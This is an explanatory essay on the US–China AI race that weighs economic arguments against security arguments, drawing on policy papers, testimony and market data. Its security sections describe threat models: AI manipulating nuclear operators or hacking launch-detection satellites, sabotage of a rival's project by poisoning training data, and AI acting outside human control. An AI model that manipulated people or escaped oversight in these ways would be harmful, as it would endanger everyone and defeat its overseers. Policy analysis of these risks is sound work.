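# The US–China AI Race: The Economic Case, the Security Case and the Gap Between Models

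## What the race claim says and the terms needed to test it

The "AI race" is the usual name for the competition between the United States and China to build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Many American politicians, AI companies and analysts believe the United States must not lose it. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the national strategy the White House released that July, says the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance" and predicts that the winner will gain economically and militarily. On 13 September 2026, President Donald Trump said "whoever wins AI wins". He was answering a reporter who had asked whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation, a day after Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had called for a slowdown, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

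The claim contains two arguments that its supporters rarely separate. The economic argument is that a country that falls behind in AI will end up poorer than it could have been, or poorer than its rival. The security argument is that a rival with better AI will have a stronger army, better spies and more influence over other countries. That September, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, made only the security argument, telling reporters that losing the American edge "would be a national security threat", as AsiaOne reported. Company leaders tend to use both. Amodei has warned that China could overtake the United States "economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history of the idea in the AI policy publication Transformer. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, cited competition with China in support of every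 proposal it sent the White House for the Action Plan, from new data centres to looser copyright rules.

### From the 2017 plan to Kimi K3

American fears of losing date from 2017, when China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), China was to keep pace with the world's advanced level by 2020, lead in some technologies and applications by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. Like Americans now, the Chinese planners combined an economic case with a security case, describing AI as a new engine of economic development and a new focus of international competition that bears on national security. They also listed original theory, core algorithms and high-end chips among the things China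 lacked.

People in Washington soon used the race to argue for several different policies. Transformer reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate in 2018 that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would cause American firms to fall behind Chinese ones. Defence contractors used the rivalry to argue for military spending on AI, and the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former head, recommended tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed sweeping export controls in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released.

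In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day Trump took office and revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, took R1 as proof that the race was close and that Biden's rules had held American companies back. The rivalry, which Biden's officials had cited to justify restricting chip sales, thus became a reason to deregulate at home. The Action Plan followed on 23 July 2025 and, according to the White House (2025), contained more than 90 federal measures on innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy.

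A year later, on 16 July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that the model had beaten the newest systems from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of front-end coding (writing the visible part of websites and apps). The headline overstated this evidence. Axios also named Claude Opus 4.8 as beaten in a broader ranking of text answers by the same evaluator, Arena, but that model had stopped being Anthropic's flagship in June. US politicians still reacted quickly. Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). Beijing called the threats "technological bullying".

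### The models, their makers and the inputs

The AI models discussed here are very large sets of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model gives useful output. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given date, usually counting only those the public can use. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was a frontier model when Kimi K3 appeared. Models lose this status quickly, and Axios noted in the same article that Anthropic and OpenAI were already building successors.

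Fable 5 is also a *closed model*. Outsiders can send it questions through Anthropic's service or a licensed host, but they cannot obtain the weights. Kimi K3 is an *open-weight model*. On 27 July 2026 Moonshot published all 2.8 trillion of its parameters on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, under a licence that lets users alter the model and run it on their own machines (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). Running a model of that size takes a bank of specialised chips, so only well-equipped organisations can do it. News reports often call such models "open-source", although a developer can publish weights and still keep the training data private. The White House sees strategic value in open models because they could become the standard in parts of business and research worldwide. It also says that they let a startup avoid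 depending on one supplier and let a hospital or ministry keep sensitive data on its own computers.

The leading American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Meta is also a large spender. The main Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot, the Qwen team at the internet company Alibaba, and Zhipu, also called Z.ai. Most of the best American models are closed, and many of the best Chinese models are open-weight. But Google, OpenAI and the chip designer Nvidia all publish some open-weight models, as the Brookings Institution researcher Chan told a committee of Congress in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026).

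*Compute* is the processing power, mainly from specialised chips, that developers need to train and run models. Companies' spending plans show how unequal it is between the US and China. By Chan's figures, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of about $160 billion each. Alibaba, one of the biggest Chinese investors in AI, planned to spend a little over $53 billion across three years, or about $18 billion a year.

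*Export controls* are the US rules that restrict sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. For example, they prevent the Dutch firm ASML from selling China its extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Chinese factories must therefore use older equipment, at a higher cost per chip.

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers everywhere do it to some extent. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's models without permission. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of sending its models millions of queries and training their own models on the replies. Beijing rejects the accusation.

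The distance between two models can be measured as a lag or a score gap, which are easy to confuse. A *lag* is the time between the first model reaching a given score and a later model matching it. In April 2026 the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind the American frontier. A *score gap* is the difference between two models' results on the same date. Converting it into months requires knowing how fast scores are rising.

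In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "superintelligence", or SI, in place of AI, though some still use the old term, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). AI developers reserve the word for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, so an official document on "superintelligence" may be about an ordinary chatbot.

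### What a country could lose

"Losing" can mean that a country's developers make less capable models than its rival's do, that they reach fewer of the world's users, or that the country's own businesses, hospitals and government offices use AI less, whoever made it. The spread of a technology into everyday use across an economy is called *diffusion*.

The White House wants success in all of these at once. Its Action Plan calls for the most powerful systems in the world and for American AI to become the global "gold standard", and it identifies slow adoption as the real bottleneck at home, especially in large organisations and in fields such as health care. Success in one of the three does not guarantee success in the others. In April 2026 Chan reported that American models led on most benchmarks and American companies earned far more from their models, but Chinese models had overtaken American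 ones in total downloads on Hugging Face. Which country was "reaching more users" therefore depended on whether reach was measured by revenue or by downloads.

When an American company adopts a Chinese model, the United States loses market share but gains in diffusion. Airbnb's customer-service agent, for example, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, has praised as fast, capable and cheap. American model developers lost a customer to a competitor, but an American business is using AI, probably for less than it would otherwise have paid.

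Policy depends on which loss a government most wants to avoid. If the danger is that China will have the more capable models, it makes sense to deny Chinese developers the best chips. But Sacks has defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", meaning American chips, models and software together. By that definition, a Chinese developer that buys Nvidia chips is partly an American success, and Transformer reports that Sacks has preferred Chinese AI running on American chips to giving China an incentive to make its own. Amodei wants tighter controls, though both men say they want America to win.

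### Races with and without a finish line

People who agree on what is at stake may still disagree about how the race ends. In *AI Race*, an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Prasad and Welch distinguished definite races from indefinite ones. A marathon is definite because it has a clear finish, the order of the runners halfway through does not matter, and nobody can undo the result. Their example of an indefinite race is the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War. When Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, a battleship faster and more heavily armed than any other, Germany began building comparable ships. Neither side could win permanently, and either could catch up after falling behind, but each feared being weaker at any moment.

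American officials have described the race both ways. Transformer reports that after ChatGPT appeared, senior people in the Biden administration grew concerned that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities, might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to have it would gain lasting dominance. AGI is the finish line in that account. Trump also described a race with an end when he signed an order on state AI laws in December 2025, saying "There's only going to be one winner here", according to the news site LatestLY. But his quotation at the front of the Action Plan refers to the need to "achieve and maintain" dominance, which implies that the contest continues after one country takes the lead. Some of Trump's advisers, including Sriram Krishnan, have rejected the idea that AGI is near.

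The importance of any measured lag depends on whether the race has a finish line. Suppose that China trails by eight months. If there is a finish line, those months matter little until one side is about to cross it, when they may decide the outcome. If there is none, the lag puts China at some disadvantage for as long as it lasts, but China can recover. The events of 2026 do not settle whether there is a finish line. A narrowing lead is what one would expect in an open-ended contest, but a lead can also narrow in a race that has a finish.

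Prasad and Welch class the AI race as indefinite and conclude that the United States has to stay ahead the whole time. They argue that even brief parity could tempt China's leader, Xi Jinping, to act against Taiwan before the opportunity closed. But they also warn that the gap in national output could widen exponentially if China were first to develop AI that transforms its economy. That second warning is hard to reconcile with their definition, since a gap that keeps widening would be very hard to reverse. A race with no finish line may therefore still cause permanent losses if early gains compound fast enough.

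### What each argument needs

The economic and security arguments require different facts to be true, because a business can often use a foreign model, as Airbnb does, but an army cannot safely depend on its adversary's.

The economic argument requires at least one of three things to be true. The first is that being some months behind would greatly reduce a country's output, which would happen only if its firms could not rent or download the better foreign model and models a few months old were a poor substitute. The second is that profits from selling AI to the world would make up a large part of national income. The third is that a small early lead would grow by itself into a large one. The security argument depends little on who sells the most AI or how widely civilians use it. A lead in capability would have to give soldiers, spies or hackers something that the other side could not match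 or defend against in time. The leading country's government would have to put its best models to use before the lead ran out, and the rival would have to be unable to get the same capability sooner by theft, distillation or a free download. Testing either argument means checking which of its conditions hold for a lead measured in months.

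## The view that losing would be an economic catastrophe

People who warn that losing to China would ruin the American economy fear different things. Some expect China's economy to grow faster year after year until it is much larger than the American one. Others expect Chinese companies to take over world markets and collect the profits that American companies now hope for. A newer fear is a crash, because so much American investment and so many share prices now depend on AI.

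### Faster growth that compounds

Prasad and Welch fear a widening gap in national output, which would grow like compound interest. If two economies start at the same size, and one grows by 3% a year and the other by 2%, the first will be about 1% larger after one year, 5% larger after five years and 28% larger after twenty-five.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), the White House's Council of Economic Advisers asked whether AI would cause a second Great Divergence. Historians use that name for the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world. Economists trace a country's output to its labour, its capital and its total factor productivity, which measures how efficiently it uses the other two. Rich countries already have plenty of capital, so their growth comes mainly from productivity, and AI could raise productivity by letting the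 same workers and machines produce more.

The Council collected widely varying forecasts of how much AI will add to output. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects American GDP to be 0.9% to 1.6% higher after ten years. Goldman Sachs forecasts 7% for the world over the same period, and a paper from the Bank for International Settlements forecasts 20% to 45% for the United States. For comparison, the Council cited an estimate that the information technology revolution raised American GDP by about 14%.

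All those forecasts assume that AI can replace only part of human labour. The Council also cited a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which machines can do every human task and the economy grows by 45% a year. The catastrophic version of the growth argument depends on something like this. If two economies started out equal and one grew at 45% a year while the other grew at 2%, the first would be 42% larger after one year and nearly six times as large after five. But the Council did not analyse AI of that kind. Its forecasts concern what a country gains by using AI, not what it loses by developing AI second. The Council wrote that AI could raise the GDP of "countries that embrace it", in a passage quoted in Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* (2026).

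The full argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI that can do most human work would multiply a country's growth rate.
2. The country that developed it first would also be the first to use it throughout its economy.
3. The other country would be unable to build, buy or copy an equivalent for years.
4. Differences in growth rates compound, so the gap in national income would widen every year.
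5. Losing would therefore be catastrophic, because the loser's economy would end up a fraction of the size of the winner's.

The argument depends mainly on premise 3. If the second country had equivalent AI within months, both economies would soon grow at the same rate, and the winner would keep only the head start it had gained by then.

Even if every premise is true, Americans need not become poorer than they are today. Prasad and Welch use "disaster" to mean that the United States would lose its economic superiority, which they fear largely because it would matter in a war. They cite the historian Mark Harrison's account of the Second World War, in which Germany and Japan began with better forces but lost to countries with larger economies, which could replace their losses and recover from mistakes. America's large car industry, for example, helped it produce tanks and aircraft. Prasad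 and Welch infer that the United States would be less able to deter China if its economy were relatively smaller.

The Council had in mind a milder loss, growing more slowly than the leaders, and did not expect the United States to suffer it. It reported that growth in America's potential output was accelerating while China's was slowing, and suggested that AI might therefore matter especially to China.

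### Markets, standards and dependence

The most detailed description of defeat comes from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a policy group that Eric Schmidt set up to continue the work of his national commission on AI. In a passage headed "What Does Losing Look Like?", SCSP's *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness* (2022) describes a future in which China captures trillions of dollars of value from the next wave of technologies, while the United States and its allies miss most of the jobs and growth. Chinese companies replace American ones in cloud computing, social media and internet search. The scenario also covers biotechnology, energy and chips, so losing only in AI would do less damage than SCSP describes.

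In his column *What If the United States Loses the AI Race Against China?*, Ignatius quoted Mac Thornberry, a former Republican congressman who advised the project, as saying, "If we continue on the current path, we lose". Ignatius also reported that Schmidt had paid for the work, and that critics replied that the public funding SCSP wanted would subsidise Google and other companies that were already profitable.

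The Trump administration has made a shorter version of the argument. In the Action Plan, the White House expects "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem" to set the world's standards and collect the rewards. An ecosystem here means models and chips, and the companies, tools and users that depend on them. When the plan came out, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning "non-negotiable" and said the measures would ensure that the world "continues to run on American technology", according to the White House. Amazon's endorsement, printed in the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), cited AI's potential to drive economic growth. These statements describe the rewards of winning but don't estimate the cost of losing. Sacks came closer to a warning in January 2026, when he worried that "we could lose the AI race" if the states passed 1,200 different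 AI laws, Fortune (2026) reported.

In the Daily Caller's *China Could Win AI Fight* (2025), Nathan Picarsic and Emily de La Bruyère of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argue that Beijing cares less about having the best models than about getting cheap ones into use everywhere. Once businesses around the world run on Chinese AI platforms, they expect those platforms to favour Chinese products such as farm drones and robotaxis, allowing Chinese companies to take those markets too. This would explain how China could profit from models that its companies give away. They call the result "a disastrous scenario for the United States". They also reject the race metaphor because they think size rather than speed will decide the contest. They want Washington to protect the home market and encourage American companies to publish open models.

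Others share parts of this view. Atkinson (2026), in *The Case for Policy Transformation to Avoid Losing the Techno-Economic-Trade War*, predicted that China would soon overtake the United States in many of the advanced, internationally traded industries that national power depends on. In September, Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warned that the frontier models America has bet on could be losing ground to a cheaper and more open alternative.

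The argument can be written out as follows:

1. Businesses and governments around the world will settle on one country's models, chips and standards.
2. They will choose China's if American companies fall behind in quality, price or scale.
3. Switching later will cost so much that Chinese companies will keep these customers and win related markets as well.
4. The profits and jobs that go to China will be a large part of what Americans would otherwise have earned.
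5. Losing would therefore be catastrophic, because the United States would suffer a large and lasting loss of income.

The economic conclusion rests mainly on premise 4. The American loss could be modest even if the whole world were tied to Chinese AI, provided that the companies selling AI earn little compared with what businesses gain from using it. SCSP's scenario does not separate AI's share of the trillions from the other technologies' share.

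SCSP predicts that the United States would be "plunged into a depression" in a scenario where China annexes Taiwan and then cuts off America's supply of chips and rare earth minerals. By SCSP's figure, Taiwan made 92% of the world's most advanced chips. The depression would result from foreign coercion rather than lost sales, which makes it a security harm with economic effects. China could do this without the best AI models, as long as it controlled the supplies.

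Much of the other damage SCSP describes is of the same kind. Allies that rely on Chinese technology become unwilling to oppose Beijing in a crisis, and Chinese hackers threaten power grids and ports. Picarsic and de La Bruyère likewise fear that Beijing would control how the world's data is used and what information people see. For all of them, catastrophe means that Americans must defer to China because it can withhold or disrupt something they need, which could happen even if the United States remained rich.

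### A crash in American markets

While he was still Trump's adviser, Sacks warned that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession and said "We can't afford to go backwards", according to Asianet Newsable. In May 2026, two months after leaving the post, he wrote that stopping progress in AI "would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy", as Fortune (2026) reported. By catastrophe he means a recession, which is more ordinary and more immediate than national decline.

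Sacks was talking about a halt to AI progress or investment, whatever caused it. To make his warning a reason to fear China, one has to add that investors are betting on American leadership in particular:

1. American growth, investment and household wealth now depend heavily on AI.
2. Investors pay today's share prices because they expect American companies to lead and to earn most of the profits.
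3. If China took the lead, investors would sell their shares and companies would cancel their data centres.
4. Spending would then fall far enough to cause a severe recession.
5. Losing would therefore be catastrophic.

The argument depends mainly on premise 3, and market reactions to Chinese releases are the direct test of it. Most of the published figures concern premise 1.

The dependence is clearest in investment. American business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7% in the third quarter of 2026, and investment in information processing equipment grew at 37.4% (Wiseman 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). Business investment had not grown so fast since 2020 (Rainey 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, attributed almost all of the growth in investment to AI and argued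 that the boom was taking builders and other resources away from the rest of the economy. Bloomberg expected the six largest cloud companies to spend more than $850 billion on AI projects in 2026, 83% more than in 2025 (*32万亿美元市值背后*, 2026, on the Chinese news site Phoenix, 凤凰网).

The boom looks less extraordinary when compared with earlier decades. US Federal Reserve researchers found that investment in equipment and intellectual property, as a share of GDP, was about 0.8 percentage points higher in early 2026 than in 2024 but still slightly below its 2000 peak, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026).

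Estimates of AI's share of economic growth differ much more. Sacks put it at 75% for the first quarter of 2026. In August, PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) put it at about 33%. In November, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, estimated that AI investment had added about 1.3 percentage points to recent growth, EconoTimes reported.

Such figures can mislead because much of the equipment is imported. GDP counts only what a country produces itself, so when an American company buys an imported server, statisticians add the price to investment and subtract the same amount as an import. The economist Menzie Chinn's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026) found that in the third quarter, investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. A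 sudden end to the boom would reduce those imports too, so the immediate fall in GDP would be much smaller than the 75% figure suggests. But Chinn's comparison leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which employs American workers and would also stop.

American savers are also heavily exposed to AI through the stock market. *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets* (Bianco, 2026) reports that 41 companies linked to AI made up 48.68% of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, in October 2026. The list is broad and includes eight electricity and other utilities and four makers of capital equipment. According to Bloomberg figures in 凤凰网, the index had gained almost $32 trillion since ChatGPT appeared, and ten companies, all connected with AI, accounted for more than half of that. Bloomberg also examined more than 70 pension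 funds and found that about 44% of their shareholdings, worth $610 billion, were in technology companies. People with no interest in AI may therefore have a good part of their retirement savings invested in it.

Falling share prices harm the wider economy when people feel poorer and spend less. Josh Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, used the standard estimate that households cut spending by about two cents for every dollar of stock market wealth they lose. A loss of $10 trillion would then reduce spending by about $200 billion, or 0.65% of GDP. Bivens thought this would slow growth substantially but probably would not push an otherwise healthy economy into recession. For Premise 4 to hold, companies would therefore also have to stop building, or the losses would have to spread through lenders.

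Lenders have more at stake than they used to. Technology companies issued $296 billion of investment-grade bonds between January and mid-October 2026, more than any other industry outside finance, according to 凤凰网. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) lists AI among the risks to financial stability that its market contacts named most often in a survey that spring.

A large sell-off did come in November 2026, after the US midterm elections, because investors feared that newly elected Democrats would slow the construction of data centres, as 凤凰网 reported. By the middle of the month AI shares had lost $6 trillion, according to International Business Times' *AI Stocks Lose $6 Trillion. Pension Funds Face Hidden Exposure Risks* (2026). At Bivens's two cents in the dollar, a loss of that size would cut household spending by about $120 billion. The episode supports premise 1,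 since a threat to AI construction moved the whole market, but not premise 3, because China had not taken the lead.

A crash could also cause the loss of leadership rather than result from it. In *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Richard Gray and Michael Gary argue that America's lead in AI depends partly on resilient capital markets. Investors have given companies like OpenAI high valuations despite limited revenue, and their money pays for the data centres. If disappointing profits led them to withdraw it, American developers would have less to spend on staying ahead, even if no Chinese model had overtaken theirs.

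## The view that national security is the reason to lead

A country could earn as much from AI as its rival and still be less safe. In a footnote to *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei wrote that he wanted to stop China "gaining military dominance", not to deny it the benefits of AI for science, medicine and quality of life. Poor countries can be dangerous too. North Korea's hackers have stolen billions, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang noted in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). A large economy does help a country fight a long war, as Prasad and Welch argue, and it pays for chips. But people who put security first fear things that could happen whether American incomes rose or fell: disarming attacks, hacked power grids, lost battles, the spread of surveillance, and AI that nobody can control.

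American officials have seldom explained how a lead in AI would prevent such things. Trump said "whoever wins AI wins" without explaining why. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was more specific in 2024, when it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). In a post on the forum LessWrong, Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis, reported the journalist Garrison Lovely's objection that the commission had cited no evidence that the Chinese government was pursuing AGI to gain a decisive advantage. The detailed reasoning comes mostly from researchers and company leaders such as Amodei, whose firm competes with the Chinese developers he wants to keep from buying chips.

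### An advantage that nobody could resist

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to bring "complete world domination". In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei described how AI might provide one. He imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" made up of millions of copies of a model that surpasses Nobel Prize winners in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as people. If one country's military controlled it and nobody else had an equivalent, he wrote, the contest would resemble "a war between humans and mice". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, had already argued in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that perhaps only nuclear weapons offered a comparable military advantage.

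Amodei is not confident that a country could deter an AI-enabled conquest by threatening to use nuclear weapons. Powerful AI might locate and strike nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or hack the satellites that detect launches. It might also let one country take over another through surveillance and propaganda alone, without any single moment that seemed to justify a nuclear response. He accepts that all of this may be infeasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that.

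Hendrycks and his co-authors distinguish two degrees of superiority. A state with "subnuclear dominance" might be able to wreck a rival's infrastructure with a sudden cyberattack, but would still have to fear nuclear retaliation. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would be free of that fear, perhaps because it had made the oceans "transparent", so that missile submarines could no longer hide, or had built a missile defence that could stop whatever survived its first strike.

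To gain a monopoly of that kind, the leader would have to build the sensors or interceptors, deploy them over huge areas and trust them to work the first time. It would have to finish before its rival developed or stole comparable AI, which suggests it would need a lead of years. Supporters reply that a short lead could grow if AI speeds up its own development. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a tenfold acceleration, at which the leader would make almost seven years of ordinary progress in eight months. But faster research does not speed up construction to the same degree. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues point out that even brilliant ideas must pass through procurement and production. A takeover by hacking or propaganda would require less building, and so perhaps a shorter lead.

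Some scholars doubt that any lead would be enough. Rendall and colleagues report that James Fearon, a political scientist and contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that nuclear states could protect their weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Other analysts they cite think espionage would make any advantage short-lived.

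Mateusz adds that a much stronger country often fails to impose its will. The United States failed in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, have stone-age tools and still repel outsiders who try to make contact. These cases show that better weapons do not guarantee political control, at least with the sacrifices the stronger side is willing to make. They are weaker evidence about whether one nuclear power could disarm another, which would terrify the loser even if the winner could not govern it afterwards.

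In *The Race to What?*, a reply to Amodei, Bauschard (2026) asked how a "marginal advantage on a frontier model" becomes military domination. Amodei has described several possible routes, but nobody has shown that any of them works. Benchmarks cannot settle the question, because they test existing models on tasks people know how to grade, while Amodei fears what a future model might invent. CAISI's eight-month figure for DeepSeek does not measure how close either country is to a disarming weapon.

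### Why a rival might sabotage the leader

Eric Schmidt, whose policy group warned in 2022 of losing to China, has also argued against trying to win outright. He wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that if the United States came close to building superintelligence, China would have good reason to stop the project, because it would be at the Americans' mercy if they kept control of the system and in danger along with everyone else if they lost control. Washington would have the same reason to stop a Chinese project. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

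An attacker could start by spying on the project, then blackmail an insider into tampering with the training data so that the finished model performed poorly. If that failed, it could openly hack the data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant, and as a last resort it could fire missiles. These attacks would be hard to prevent. An underground data centre would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff, and the paper estimates that it would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and push total spending to several hundred billion dollars.

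Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this makes a race for monopoly self-defeating, because the closer the leader gets, the more reason its rival has to attack. They do not object to competition itself, and they want the United States to make its own advanced chips and drones and to keep AI chips away from terrorists and rogue states.

Their own historical example suggests that states may hesitate to attack. Washington seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but never attacked, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Saboteurs would also have to know when to act. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. A government might therefore strike too late, or attack a data centre that was only running chatbots. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections partly to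 avoid such mistakes.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that mutual deterrence would have the advantage of slowing both sides down. But it also warns that if developers learned to protect their projects from hackers and saboteurs, a rival could threaten them only with missiles, which would make the standoff dangerously unstable.

The sabotage argument and the case for racing both assume that a decisive advantage is possible. Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that a false belief in such an advantage could be enough to start a conflict. His testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, drew on a paper he had written with Joel Predd. They listed five problems: sudden "wonder weapons", wider shifts in the balance of power, amateurs who learn to make dangerous weapons,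 AI that acts outside human control, and instability caused by the race itself. Only the first two give a country a reason to be ahead. Amateurs and uncontrolled AI would threaten both countries whoever led, and a harder race would make the instability worse.

### Finding software flaws first

A better model can change the balance in cyber security quickly, because nobody has to build a factory or train an army to use it. Large programs contain mistakes, including some that let intruders in, called vulnerabilities. Whoever finds one first can repair it or exploit it. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, gives the example of the company's own Claude Mythos Preview, which can find vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. If a Chinese company had built an equally capable model first, the paper argues, Beijing could have used it to get deeper into critical American infrastructure.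 Instead, Anthropic could offer the model to selected partners for defence. With its help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025.

Defenders benefit from a lead only if they finish their repairs before it runs out. Browser makers can do that because they update their software often. Power grids and water systems are harder to repair. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that operators often cannot stop the machinery to install a fix, and that the company that wrote the software may no longer exist. Some flaws therefore stay open for years or even decades. A lead of eight months might be more than enough time to fix a browser but far too little to fix a power station. An attacker needs less time, because a single unrepaired flaw may be enough. A short lead is therefore more useful to a government that wants to break into such systems than to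 one that wants to protect them. Amodei is more hopeful about defence. He thinks it could keep up with AI attacks, and ideally outpace them, if governments and companies invest enough.

As an extreme case, Mitre asked what Washington would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the best 1% of people. A country with such AI might launch a "splendid first cyber strike", which would leave its victim unable to respond with a cyberattack of its own. But the victim would still have its missiles, and the attacker would have to bet that the victim would not use them. That is why Hendrycks and colleagues count even a cyberweapon that destroyed a country's infrastructure as subnuclear.

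### Intelligence, planning and weapons

The foreign affairs analyst Sean Durns made a more conventional military case in the Washington Examiner's *China must not be allowed to win the AI arms race*. He expects AI to speed up scouting and targeting and to let a force of a given size achieve more. He was responding to Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, who had told CNN that it "does not matter" which country gets there first. Huang also has a commercial interest, because he sells the chips that export controls restrict. Amodei expects AI to do more than Durns describes. He writes of swarms of millions or even billions of armed drones, and of a "virtual Bismarck" that advises a government on strategy.

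The military value of a lead depends on how fast armed forces can put a new model to use. According to Anthropic, a government that controls a new capability in targeting or swarm coordination could field it in "weeks, not years". If so, even a few months' lead could matter in a war. Mitre told the senators that, historically, the ability to adopt a new technology has mattered more than inventing it first. AI might, for example, change whether hiding is easier than finding, or whether a few precise weapons beat a mass of cheap ones, and the advantage would then go to whoever reorganised soonest. A country eight months behind in models but a year quicker to adopt them would be ahead in military use.

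Both could be right, but about different kinds of military change. An air force can improve image recognition on its existing drones with a software update, but it cannot replace its aircraft or retrain its commanders that way. Anthropic concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster and more effectively than democracies do.

In 2025 Amodei suggested that China could pull ahead even if its AI were no better than America's, because it has a large industrial base and could direct more talent and money to military uses. He used this point to argue for export controls, but it gives Washington as much reason to want more factories as to want better models. Bauschard complains that Amodei treats models as decisive while manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances "fade into the background".

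### Surveillance and dependence on China

Autocrats have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Amodei fears that AI will remove this limit on their power. AI could read a whole population's messages, list everyone who disagrees with the government and help the police suppress opposition before it grows. He worries most about China because it combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and an existing surveillance state. Anthropic adds that Chinese exports of surveillance technology have already helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent.

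An American lead would do little to prevent repression inside China. The police there need AI that is good enough to watch people, and a better American model would not make theirs worse. Amodei accepts that if several countries had equally powerful AI, each could still oppress its own citizens. His main remedy is to deny China chips, which would limit the quality and quantity of its AI regardless of what Americans had. No particular lead in months would be enough to prevent repression, because repression depends on whether Chinese AI is good enough for it. For some purposes it already is, and security agencies in Xinjiang use facial recognition and monitor communications on a large scale.

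Anthropic's other political fear is that countries will come to depend on Chinese technology. In its unfavourable scenario for 2028, Huawei and Alibaba run data centres in many poorer countries and offer models that are cheap and slightly worse than American ones, which gives Beijing influence over those markets. American models are still a few months ahead in this scenario, so a small lead does not prevent dependence when customers care more about price. Beijing's leverage would come mainly from Chinese companies running the servers. A ministry that rents a model from a Chinese-run data centre may lose it overnight after a quarrel with China, but it could keep using the same model if it had downloaded the open weights onto its own computers.

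Others question whether American dominance would be much better than Chinese dominance. In a response to Amodei's 2025 essay, 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* preferred an American "AI dystopia" to a Chinese one but denied that these were the only choices. Amodei shares some of this concern. He lists democratic governments and AI companies among those who might abuse powerful AI, and considers domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda illegitimate even when a democracy uses them.

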